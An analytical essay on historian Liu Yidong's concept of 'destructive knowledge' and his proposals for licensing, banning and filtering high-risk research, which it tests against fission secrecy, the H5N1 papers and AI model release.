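# Liu Yidong's proposals for controlling destructive knowledge at its research source

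## Liu Yidong and the idea of destructive knowledge

In Chinese writing on the risks of science and technology, "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识) means the core principles and techniques that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction or cause a catastrophe of similar size by other means. Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, introduced the term in 1999. In his view, the danger starts when researchers produce such knowledge, so society has to govern which research they do and publish. Arms control and product safety law mostly apply later, to the weapon, the material or the product.

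### Liu's work

Liu, born in 1961, is a research fellow at the academy's Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, where he works on the history, philosophy and strategy of science and technology. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Huge Scientific Risk and Human Security Crisis"), Liu (2020) looked back on 22 years of work on the subject and set out his argument in sixteen pages. He translates the term for destructive knowledge there as "ruin-causing knowledge".

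The works he cites in that paper show how the idea grew. A 1999 book chapter is titled "Is the aim of science the pursuit of truth?" He credits his definition to a 2000 article on the greatest challenge facing humanity. A two-part article in 2002 discussed how the growth of scientific and technical knowledge runs out of control. The subtitle of his 2007 book, *智业革命* (roughly, "The Knowledge-Industry Revolution"), names the irreversible growth of destructive knowledge as the force that will compel science, industry and society to change. A 2018 paper tied the concept to the failure of research ethics. Most recently, Liu (2024) turned to AI in *底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology"). In the abstract, he treats the surge in AI and the feeble response to it as evidence of gaps in humanity's defences against risk. In his view, those gaps and the crises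 of science and human security they cause have brought humanity into a "high-risk society". Neither the abstract nor the keywords include the term destructive knowledge.

The concept is slightly older than the best-known Western writing on the same fears. The computer scientist Bill Joy published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", meaning a threat to the survival of humanity, in 2002. In his 2015 magazine article *成也科技败也科技* ("Made by Technology, Undone by Technology"), Liu cites both men and the astronomer Martin Rees as allies. Five years later he was more critical, praising Bostrom's work on concepts and classification but objecting that research on existential risk puts asteroid strikes and engineered weapons into one category although they differ in kind.

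Existential risk is also a class of outcomes, covering anything that could end humanity, while destructive knowledge is a class of ingredients for disaster. A government could in principle list those ingredients before anything had gone wrong, which makes the idea attractive as a basis for policy. Such a policy would depend heavily on what the list included.

### What counts

Liu defines destructive knowledge as the core principles, techniques and other knowledge behind any product or scheme that could cause devastating catastrophe, especially weapons. His four examples are knowledge of nuclear fission, knowledge of chain reactions, recombinant DNA technology (joining DNA from different organisms) and gene editing (changing DNA at a chosen place). The first two are knowledge of physics and the last two are laboratory methods used daily across biology and medicine, so none is itself a weapon.

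Liu classes knowledge as destructive if its military or malicious use would have enormous destructive power, regardless of whether the knowledge is good or bad on the whole. Gene editing qualifies because of what its worst users might do with it, and it would still qualify if it had a perfect safety record in hospitals. Liu prefers this test to the old comparison of science with a double-edged sword, which in his experience leaves one side of a debate insisting on the benefits and the other on the dangers. The test shortens the argument, since the parties need only ask how bad the worst use could be. However, the class includes some of the most useful science, and calling something destructive knowledge does not settle what anyone should do about it.

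Liu mentions AI elsewhere in the same paper, though not among the four examples. He names it with synthetic biology and gene editing as a fast-moving field that alarms the public, groups AI weapons with biological ones as needing no scarce raw materials, and includes "strong AI" among the kinds of high-risk research for which scientists should need a licence. Wang Yanyu, a colleague at his institute, reports in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020) that Liu had already argued that AI can threaten human safety before it surpasses human intelligence across the board, and that it can itself produce destructive knowledge. Wang credits both points to the 2002 article.

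On that account, AI matters chiefly as a source of new entries for the list. Wang describes systems that would fit, though without calling their output destructive knowledge. In March 2018, researchers at a US Department of Energy meeting presented an AI method that had found nearly 6,000 previously unknown viruses, and "robot chemist" programs learn from known reactions how to make substances that nobody has made before. It also seems natural to infer from the definition that a trained AI model could itself be an item of destructive knowledge, because a user can get dangerous instructions from it.

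At least one writer who is not a co-author of Liu Yidong's also uses the term. Liu Xiaoting, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, translates it as "destructive knowledge" in *风险本质与发展转型* ("The Nature of Risks and the Transformation of Development", 2020) and calls such knowledge the most critical kind of risky technology. He adopts Liu Yidong's conclusion that nobody can rule out major technological risk, meaning risk large enough to threaten humanity as a whole, because the growth of destructive knowledge is irreversible. He does not test this conclusion, and his paper appeared in the same journal issue as Liu Yidong's.

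### Four premises

Liu builds on four assumptions, which he offers as starting points for a theory of major technological risk.

Liu begins with the claim that the benefits and harms of frontier technology do not cancel out. Nuclear power stations and nuclear medicine, however good, do not make up for a nuclear war, and gene therapy does not make up for a plague from a genetic weapon. With ordinary technology, the benefits can offset the harms at least in part. The internet, for example, saves people time when they search for information and wastes it when they play games. The premise is hard to defend as a general rule for weighing benefits against risks, because people routinely, and often sensibly, accept small chances of disaster for the sake of large benefits. It is much stronger as a claim about what comes after a catastrophe, because cured patients do not bring back a destroyed city,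 and if humanity is gone there is nobody left to enjoy the cures. But that claim does not show how likely a catastrophe is, so the argument has to rely on the other three premises to establish this.

The next assumption is that knowledge cannot be unmade. States that dismantle their nuclear weapons still know how to build them. Liu makes the same point about biology, where locking up a virus does not contain the knowledge of how to make or copy it. The assumption is nearly true, but building a weapon also depends partly on practical skills and working factories, which are lost as people retire and plants close. Published principles and gene sequences do not decay in this way, and they are closer to what Liu has in mind.

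Liu also describes a "chain effect", the tendency of knowledge to be applied once it exists. He describes research and development departments as the chain effect turned into an institution, since their whole purpose is to develop findings into products. He adds that the tendency is strongest where the destructive power is greatest, because a state that falls behind expects to be beaten. Fission is the clearest case. Otto Hahn discovered it through respectable chemistry research that won him a Nobel Prize. Einstein urged the United States to work on a bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would have one first, and the Manhattan Project followed. None of these steps required bad intentions, but one famous case cannot show how strong the tendency is in general. Findings that led to no weapon are easy to overlook, and Liu does not try to count them. If knowledge does tend to be applied, it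 is harder to defend forbidden zones in technology while accepting none in science, and Liu's argument for controlling research at its source depends on this point.

The last premise is that research leads to more research without end. New knowledge creates needs as well as meeting them, and once a line of work has begun, curiosity, the race for priority, competition and capital drive it on until researchers have tried every possibility. Liu quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, as saying that scientists find the deep things in nature because it is possible to find them, whether or not they are useful. He also quotes James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, on the moral duty to press forward.

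His 2015 article gives a commercial version of this that is more convincing than the quotations. Liu observes that a computer chip lasts seven or eight years. If customers waited for their chips to wear out, many technology firms would fail, so the firms must keep bringing out something better. Intel went from the 386 to the 486 and on to multi-core processors while Microsoft went from DOS through successive versions of Windows, and each company's new products made the other's last one feel slow. Other kinds of innovation, such as a new way of organising a company, come along irregularly, but firms can buy research. They put in money and get patents, of which perhaps two in ten reach the market. An economy that runs like this cannot easily stop when it has enough. Liu calls innovation that pursues profit and advantage at the expense of safety "extensive innovation", and he holds that it makes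 destructive knowledge grow, accumulate and spread, first into weapons and then into the hands of individual terrorists.

### Can knowledge grow selectively?

These premises lead Liu to his central question, which is how a society can stop the growth and spread of enormously destructive knowledge while scientific and technical knowledge as a whole keeps growing. More generally, he asks whether people can choose which knowledge to produce.

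He answers that they cannot under the present model of development, by which he means that of the developed countries, where science and the market economy have grown into one system. He says that 26 reasons support this answer, but the 2020 paper does not list them and refers to his 2002 article instead. The qualification about the present model is important because Liu does not hold that selective growth is impossible in principle. If he did, he would have no reason to propose his many rules for research.

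If knowledge cannot be unmade, research never stops, and knowledge tends to find application, then the number of dangerous applications grows with the stock of knowledge. But this does not show that the growth cannot be steered. Liu needs the strong form of the last of his four premises to show that. In this form, research goes on to exhaust every possibility, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A reader who thinks that funders and journals already steer science a good deal, and could steer it more, will not find much in the premises to change their mind, and would have to be persuaded by Liu's 26 reasons instead.

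Liu concludes that because destructive knowledge accumulates and never shrinks, the probability of a devastating catastrophe keeps rising, and that the catastrophe is certain to come unless people intervene in time.

Simple arithmetic (not Liu's) shows how the long-term risk depends on the yearly risk. If the chance of catastrophe in any year never falls below one in a thousand, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a thousand years is at least 63 percent, and it rises towards certainty after that. If the yearly chance instead starts at one in a hundred and halves every ten years, the total chance stays below 20 percent for ever. The stock of dangerous knowledge could grow in either case, and the outcome depends on whether protection improves faster than the danger grows. Liu is sure that it does not, but he bases this on the state of present-day laws, ethics codes and military deterrence,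 and the four premises alone do not establish it.

### Where the definition is vague

A rule about destructive knowledge needs an edge, and the definition leaves two things open.

One question Liu's 2020 definition leaves open is how much destruction is enough. "Enormous" has no figure attached, whether for deaths, area or the chance of recovery. A nerve agent could kill thousands of people in a city without endangering the species. If the threshold is a threat to humanity as a whole, the class excludes the chemistry of nerve agents and perhaps the knowledge needed for a single crude atomic bomb. If the threshold is lower, the class includes a large part of chemistry. Liu rightly observes that small risks can build up or combine into a major one, but this makes the line harder to draw, since a finding that is harmless alone may belong on the list because of what it could combine with. He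 refers readers to his 2007 book for a narrow and a broad sense of the term, and for "hard" and "soft" destructive knowledge, so he knows that the class has more than one possible boundary, but the 2020 definition does not choose one.

It is also unclear how far back from the weapon "core" knowledge reaches. Liu pointed out in 2015 that anyone can download the gene sequence of smallpox or of the 1918 influenza virus. To an ordinary person the sequence is a string of letters on a screen, but with a good enough DNA synthesiser it could become a virus. The core knowledge might then be the sequence, the design of the synthesiser, the chemistry of joining DNA, or the methods biologists use to read sequences. Liu's nuclear list includes fission and chain reactions but not uranium enrichment, the step that holds up most would-be bomb makers. The term "core techniques" would seem to cover enrichment,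 while "core principles" suggests basic physics and gives no reason to stop at fission.

One of Liu's own arguments makes this worse. He borrows a "short-bridge principle" from cognitive science, which holds that people can reach new knowledge only from old knowledge that lies close to it. Every item of destructive knowledge therefore has harmless-looking predecessors. Before those predecessors exist, a ban would be early enough to work, but nobody can tell what to forbid. Once they exist and the danger is plain, the chain effect has already taken hold. Hardly anyone would agree to a forbidden zone wide enough to be effective, and a narrow one is easy to set up but does not work. Liu presents this as an extension of the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to control before anyone can foresee its effects. The problem applies just as well to his own definition.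 A ban on fission research in 1939 would have come after Hahn's result was in print, and in 1932 hardly anybody had a reason to ban research on the physics of the neutron.

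## Whether to control research or only its uses

Many people who say that science should have no forbidden zones accept them in technology. Liu thinks this is inconsistent because the chain effect links findings to applications. In his view, anyone who accepts limits on technology must also accept limits on science, and control has to start with research.

If some technologies must stay off limits and science tends to lead to them, it follows that society must intervene somewhere, but not that it must control research. It could control manufacturing or the supply of materials instead. Controlling research is the right choice only if these later controls fail. Liu spends much of his 2020 paper arguing that they do, listing ten "loopholes" in humanity's defences.

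One of the ten is about the hope of keeping a technology's good uses and dropping its bad ones. Liu gives six reasons to doubt this. People disagree about which uses are bad, since the army that ordered an atomic bomb considers it a success. Some harms appear only after years, as with the pesticide DDT, and firms leave others uncorrected to save money. Competition also pushes states to build weapons they would rather do without. Several of these reasons are criticisms of ordinary regulation, which often corrects harms eventually, as when most countries stopped farmers from using DDT. But Liu has in mind cases where the first misuse kills millions, and regulating afterward would be too late.

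### Ethics review and law

Most scientists need a salary, a laboratory and a journal, and the institutions that provide these can require ethics review. China has moved in this direction since Liu's paper. In March 2022 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued national opinions on the ethics of science and technology (*Studies in Dialectics of Nature* editors, 2022).

Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024) of Tsinghua University, in *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点* (roughly, "Ethics Governance and the New Scientific Revolution"), agree with Liu Yidong that ethical problems now arise as early as basic research. They propose interdisciplinary review committees, continual risk assessment and better education. Duan (2025), in *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, goes further, calling for ethical boundaries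 on inquiry itself, legal thresholds and a principle of proportionality. They all want to govern research as well as its uses, but they disagree with Liu Yidong about whether flexible review is enough.

Liu answers that ethics and law do not reach every laboratory. He counts 233 countries and regions with differing rules, as well as the high seas, desert islands and hackers who obey nobody. His example is the "three-parent" baby born in 2016. The technique moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit the mother's faulty mitochondria. The United States did not allow it, so an American team carried it out in Mexico. Liu adds that society can live with a few ordinary offenders because each does limited harm, whereas a discovery only has to be made once for the knowledge to become available.

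The Mexican case is weaker than the principle it illustrates. Britain had legalised this kind of treatment in 2015, so the team exploited a disagreement between countries about medicine. That does not show that a country would welcome research on an engineered plague. The point about a single discovery is much better, and I expect any defender of ethics review to struggle to answer it.

Source control has the same weakness as control of uses, because a worldwide research ban fails if one laboratory breaks it, and a laboratory is easier to hide than a factory.

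Liu also objects to review because of what he calls the law of "high-position concealment", which holds that less able people cannot spot the risks that more able people create, just as drug testers in sport trail behind the chemists. This is a fair warning to ethics committees, but it is at least as much of a problem for anyone who has to judge a line of research before it has produced results. Liu did not soften his view after the national opinions came out, and in August 2024 he was still writing in *应急伦理治理* ("Emergency Response Ethics Governance") about the failure of science ethics.

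### Responsible researchers

Researchers usually understand a danger before any official does, and they are present when the work happens. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026), philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, rely partly on this in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的"可能"与"应当"* (roughly, "What AI Can Do and What It Should Do"). They want technical experts and ethicists to assess directions in AI beforehand and halt some of them. They also want outside supervision, but warn that experts who will not restrain themselves can get around many layers of it. Their model is "responsible innovation", a movement, strong in Europe, to have researchers consider the social effects of their work from the start.

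Liu replies that a few irresponsible people are enough to cause a disaster, and that responsible people can cause one too. His examples are again Hahn, whose Nobel Prize he takes as proof that the research was responsible, and the Manhattan Project, which he says was responsible innovation to Americans but extremely irresponsible from the standpoint of humanity. He also faults the European movement for never asking which research is the most dangerous.

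A Nobel Prize is awarded for a discovery, so it is not evidence that the discoverer was careful. The Manhattan Project is a better example of how little personal conscience did against a state at war. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, left in late 1944 once he knew that Germany had no bomb, and the work went on without him. Otto Hahn, who discovered nuclear fission, had no warning to act on, and a licensing authority would have had none either.

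### Deterrence

No two great powers have fought a nuclear war since 1945, despite decades of hostility. Defenders of deterrence explain this by saying that a government has a strong reason not to attack if it expects to be destroyed in return. Liu thinks this record has misled people into expecting a similar balance with genetic, AI and nanotechnology weapons.

Liu attributes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to luck, citing the crises and accidents that nearly led to one. Luck and deterrence could both have played a part, and the historical record doesn't show how much each contributed. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 47 percent chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2020. Those 75 years therefore give equally weak support to the claims that the danger was small and that deterrence did nothing.

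Liu's argument about newer weapons does not depend on the history. He says that biological and AI weapons need no scarce raw materials, so terrorists, companies and lone enthusiasts may get them, and governments no longer control who can destroy whom. Deterrence requires an attacker who can be identified and has something to lose. An epidemic may spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack, and threats cannot deter an accidental leak from a "defensive" programme. Liu shows convincingly that threats of retaliation are not enough, but this does not settle whether controls on materials and equipment would work.

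### Fissile material and computer chips

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Liu's inference, because governments have limited the technology without forbidding nuclear physics. The basic physics has been public for decades. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from open sources, and they produced a credible design. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. This is partly because of treaties, alliances and political choice, and partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to get and inspectors can look for them.

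The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Keeping enrichment techniques secret was worthwhile, even though keeping fission secret would have been hopeless. This supports controlling a narrow class of engineering knowledge, which is much less than Liu asks for.

Frontier AI appears similar to the nuclear case because developers train the strongest models on large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022. Liu's remark about scarce materials is therefore only half right for AI, since silicon is plentiful but the factories that can make advanced chips are scarce.

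Wang Xingfu's *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the Age of AI", 2025) describes how finished AI models spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and R1 free of charge. By March 2025, web portals, cloud platforms and government systems in China had connected to them, and people were using them in medicine, education and business. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips designed to comply with earlier American export rules. It also released smaller versions of R1 that run on a single desktop graphics card.

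Every atomic bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a government can prevent a group from building any bombs by keeping these materials from it. Keeping AI chips from the group would not stop it from downloading a model that somebody else has trained. Once a developer has published a model, others can copy it, which makes it more like the smallpox sequence than like plutonium. Chips still limit how many copies anyone can run at once and how large those copies can be.

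This suggests that the best time to control AI is between training and release, though that inference goes beyond anything Liu says. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei's advance assessments could be done then. Control at that stage partly meets Liu's aim because it comes before control of uses, but it does not require a ban on the underlying science.

### The disaster and laboratory figures

Liu supports his claim of rising danger with two sets of numbers. The first comes from a 2008 thesis by Liu Wen at the University of Science and Technology of China, based on an emergency events database that Liu Yidong attributes to the World Health Organization. It reports about 6,152 technological disasters from 1900 to 2006, with 92 percent in the last 30 years and nearly exponential growth.

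The percentages imply roughly 190 disasters a year in the last three decades and only six or seven a year before that, even though mine explosions, shipwrecks and railway crashes were frequent then. Poor records must account for much of the difference. The database appears to be EM-DAT, which began in 1988, so its compilers had to add earlier disasters later. Its technological disasters are mainly industrial and transport accidents, so even a real rise would be little evidence about weapons or engineered viruses. The raw count also doesn't adjust for growth in population, factories and traffic.

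The second set concerns American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, which US law calls "select agents". Liu writes that leaks rose from 16 in 2004 to 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010. The numbers originate in a 2012 paper by officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), they count reports of possible thefts, losses and releases. The officials thought the increase probably reflected more outreach and education, including guidance issued in early 2008. They found 11 infections among laboratory workers in seven years, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else.

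The annual reports to Congress, which the CDC (2017) released under a freedom of information request, show how much the number of incident reports differed from the number of confirmed releases. Their totals differ slightly from Liu's, partly because officials removed some incident reports after review.

| Period | All reports | Possible releases | Confirmed releases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2003 to 2006 | 83 | 46 | 5 |
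| 2007 | 71 | 58 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 | 103 | 2 |
| 2009 | 243 | 196 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 250 | 3 |
| 2011 | 247 | 235 | 1 |
| 2012 | 247 | 238 | 0 |

Reports more than tripled between 2007 and 2009, while confirmed releases barely changed. The timing fits a change in reporting, because NSAR's *SA Gram*, a list of official notices to laboratories, dates the new guidance to 27 February 2008. In 2010, at least 153 of the 250 possible releases came from laboratories exempt from registration, mostly clinical ones that had handled a patient's sample before anyone knew what was in it. Those incidents were unrelated to research into destructive knowledge.

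However, from 2009 the officials used "confirmed" only where a person or animal fell ill, so an escape that infected nobody would not count. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* records that the number of high-containment laboratories had grown since 2001, so some of the increase may be real.

Later figures do not continue Liu's curve. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022), which regulates these laboratories, received 158 release reports for 2020. It received 215 for 2023 and 273 for 2024, which is close to the level of 2010, and none of the 2024 incidents made anyone ill. Small accidents are also a poor guide to rare large ones. Liu would have done better to cite the 1979 anthrax release from the Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, which killed more than 60 people and is stronger evidence of the danger of secret weapons work than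 hundreds of reports about spills and needle pricks.

Liu's passage on American biological weapons has a worse problem. It claims that US agencies have concentrated on pathogens aimed at particular races and that the military admitted to running about 130 bioweapons research facilities. His source for both claims is an article by Larry Romanoff on Global Research, a Canadian website that regularly publishes conspiracy theories. In early 2020 it carried articles by Romanoff claiming that COVID-19 came from the United States. Liu mentions a Defense Department report to Congress but does not identify it or cite it directly. The claims are not reliable unless a primary document supports them. His wider point does not depend on them, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, which can produce knowledge that an attacker could use. He also cites a much sounder example,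 the US government's approval in 2018 of disputed experiments to modify bird flu viruses.

### From growing danger to certain catastrophe

Liu's boldest claim, that catastrophe is certain unless people intervene, holds only if the yearly risk does not fall too quickly. His 2020 paper gives no figures for this risk, so the numbers here are illustrative. A constant risk of 0.5 percent a year adds up to about 39 percent over a century, but a risk that starts at 0.5 percent and halves every decade never totals more than about 10 percent.

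Catastrophe may still be unavoidable even if the yearly risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk is one in 200 in the first year, one in 201 in the second, one in 202 in the third, and so on. The chance of catastrophe within a century is then about 33 percent, and over a long enough time it approaches certainty. The long-run chance stays below certainty only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Liu is therefore right that slow improvement may not save anyone, but faster improvement is possible. Nuclear knowledge has kept growing since 1986, while the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. Fewer warheads do not guarantee a lower chance of war, but they show that a danger can shrink while the knowledge behind it remains.

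By 2024, Liu was putting the "probability of doom" from mainstream AI development at 10 to 50 percent. He gives this estimate in the abstract of *人工智能B模式* ("AI Mode B"), without specifying a time period or method. Even a 10 percent risk, if the estimate were sound, would justify drastic precautions without proof that disaster is inevitable.

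## Licences, research bans and control of publication

Liu thinks that ordinary ethics and law cannot reach every laboratory and that better committees would not be enough. In a single paragraph of his 2020 paper, he proposes "hard ethics" (硬伦理), a set of compulsory rules for researchers worldwide. He concedes that the rules are severe but says that the danger requires them.

### The five elements

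Hard ethics puts safety first and accepts forbidden zones (科研禁区), lines of research that nobody may pursue. Liu would impose a lifetime ban on anyone who broke the ethical rules or the law. They could no longer work in the field concerned or publish research, apparently in any field. One breach is enough, and he sets no lighter penalty for a minor breach, such as skipping a form, than for making a dangerous virus.

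China has tried part of what Liu Yidong proposes. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years, and the authorities barred him for life from assisted-reproduction work and from state research grants. He returned to gene-editing research soon after his release in 2022. *He Jiankui's unprecedented offense and worrying comeback* (Liu Zhongxuan, Xu Jingyi and Shi Jiayou, 2024) traces China's reform of research ethics law to this scandal. Liu Yidong's ban would cover the whole field as well as the grants, but somebody would still have to enforce it against a scientist with private money.

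Liu also proposes licensing researchers in high-risk fields, and names synthetic biology (building organisms or their parts to a design), gene editing and strong AI. A national or international authority would issue the licences and revoke them after a breach. Holders would have to follow codes such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' 2007 declaration on the idea of science, which requires scientists to assess every possible consequence of their work. They must change course or even stop if they find a danger, and must suspend the work and alert the public if they cannot decide alone.

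Published results from high-risk fields would carry a tracing code to show that the author holds a licence. The requirement would cover text, photographs and video, in print or online. AI systems, working alone or helping human staff, would remove anything without a valid code.

These measures need the same law in every country, and Liu wants states to make it through the United Nations and similar bodies. The General Assembly cannot legislate, and a treaty binds only the states that join it, so rivalry between states is an obstacle. The nearest precedent is Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups, but it does not restrict research or publication. National constitutions would also limit such laws. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that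 the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech, and a rule that deletes uncoded AI research would conflict with that ruling.

The last element of Liu's proposals concerns scientific method. He describes present science as flat, with one dimension for phenomena and another for analysis, and wants to add a third for values, so that ethics and law guide research from inside. He pairs this with a cap on the total amount of major technological risk. The cap addresses a real problem, because many projects that are tolerable individually can add up to an intolerable danger. But Liu gives no unit for measuring the total. The cap is also hard to reconcile with his rule that society should develop a technology only if it can control the harm, because it allows some uncontrolled risk as long as the total stays low enough.

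### A team with a stronger AI model

Suppose a company team finds a new method for training AI and expects it to produce a model much more capable than any existing one. Liu does not work through a case like this, so the application here is an inference from his rules.

| Step | What Liu specifies | What he leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Some research is off limits to everyone | Which research, and who writes or amends the list |
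| Licence | Researchers in "strong AI" need one from a national or international authority | What counts as strong AI, which authority prevails in a dispute, and whether the company needs a licence too |
| Research | The team assesses the consequences, stops if it must, and alerts the public if it cannot decide | Who checks the team's assessment |
| Publication | Results carry a code that proves the author's licence | Whether anyone reads the work first, and what the team must leave out |
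| Posting without a code | AI systems delete the work, and a breach of the rules costs the author the licence and a lifelong ban | Whether a missing code is itself a breach, and what happens to copies |
| Appeal | Nothing | Who hears it, on what grounds and how soon |

The publication step has the most serious gap, because the code identifies only the author and not the content. A licensed team could therefore publish its complete method under a valid code, while a student without a licence could not post a harmless result from the same field. Keeping destructive knowledge out of print would require a reviewer to read each paper before release, with the power to refuse it, and Liu does not provide for one.

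Strong AI is also a poor boundary. The term usually means a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, and a company could deny that its next model will qualify. The duty to alert the public may also backfire, because if a team announces that it has suspended work on a powerful training method, its rivals learn that the method exists.

Deletion would produce many mistakes even with good software. In an invented example, people post a million items in a month, and 100 of them contain uncoded high-risk research. A filter that catches 99 of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else also wrongly deletes about 10,000 others. Roughly 99 of every 100 deletions would be errors, so the lack of an appeal matters. The same problem arises whenever a filter looks for something rare. The filter would also have to recognise advances in AI that may be beyond the systems it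 runs on. Liu sees the same weakness in human overseers who judge people more able than themselves.

### The forbidden zone dilemma

Liu uses the term "forbidden zone dilemma" to describe how research bans come either too early to be targeted or too late to work, and are either too broad for states to accept or too narrow to be effective.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would sustain the reaction, so he could not have told a government which experiments to ban.

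Most calls to prohibit research come after the research has been done. In *Science as Speech*, Ram (2017) describes how Americans immediately called for regulation or prohibition when Chinese researchers reported editing genes in human embryos in 2015, and notes that cloning and embryonic stem cells had provoked similar outcries. China's own reforms came after He Jiankui's experiment.

Hard ethics does ease the dilemma, and this is the best argument for Liu's scheme, better than the one he makes. A government can license a whole field before it knows which finding will be dangerous, and biologists who would oppose a ban on gene editing might tolerate a licence for it. The authority could then keep its outright bans few and narrow.

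Licensing requires somebody to pick the right fields in advance, and hardly anyone would have picked Otto Hahn's in 1938. A licence also does not prevent a discovery. The authority knows whom to contact, but it must then act before the news spreads. After Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann published their evidence for fission in January 1939, physicists in several countries confirmed it within weeks.

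Liu's answer to slow decisions is bottom-line thinking, which means deciding by the worst outcome. In his 2024 abstract, Liu says that it settles questions that people deliberate on without deciding because they disagree. An authority that worked this way could move quickly, but if the worst imaginable outcome is enough to justify a ban, much basic physics, chemistry and biology would qualify, creating the wide forbidden zone that Liu says nobody will accept.

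The lifelong ban makes early warning harder. An authority that wants to hear about a surprising result on the day it happens depends on laboratory staff, who will hesitate to report it if doing so could end their careers. To encourage reporting, American aviation regulators have since 1976 let pilots disclose many of their own errors in confidence, with some protection from penalties.

### The fission papers

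In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and asked him to consider withholding any finding relevant to a chain reaction. Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it for a time. Leading physicists in Britain were willing to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie was not. His group published in March, declined a more formal proposal in early April, and on 22 April published an estimate that made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the prospect of a nuclear explosive. The Americans had meanwhile given up withholding their results and published as well.

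A second attempt, in 1940, went much better. Europe was at war, and a paper from Berkeley that June on a new element heavier than uranium had alarmed the British. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him manuscripts on fission, and a committee advised which ones to hold. The authors agreed to wait, usually with their submission dates recorded so that they kept credit for their discoveries. The report of plutonium's discovery was not published until 1946.

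Szilard also persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements on graphite, a possible reactor material. German physicists got their own measurements wrong and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, which had many other problems.

The voluntary system worked without licences or penalties, but it had advantages that Liu cannot count on. The field was small, most authors knew one another, and they feared the same enemy. The system also came too late to hide fission itself and protected only particular results that followed from it.

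Withholding papers can reveal that secret research is under way, even if it keeps the results hidden. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in flu research to stand in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That December a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

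The journals held the papers while the debate continued. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but it lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and new data, then reversed its position and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

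One reason for the reversal was that the board had wanted officials to share the missing details with scientists and health agencies that needed them, but the US government could not find a workable way to do it. Liu's codes would not have helped, since both groups were well-qualified, publicly funded teams that would surely have held licences. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta that September, before the board made any recommendation.

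The Dutch government came closer to what Liu proposes. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence in April, and his university challenged the requirement in court. That procedure had a named authority, a decision within weeks and a route of appeal, all of which hard ethics lacks.

No known outbreak or attack has come from the two papers. That is mildly reassuring, but the same would probably be true if publication had created a small yearly risk. The dispute supports Liu's case for early control, because it began only after the viruses existed. A reviewer could have prevented both the papers and the risk of a laboratory accident by refusing the funding.

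### Code-breaking by AI

The most recent test comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

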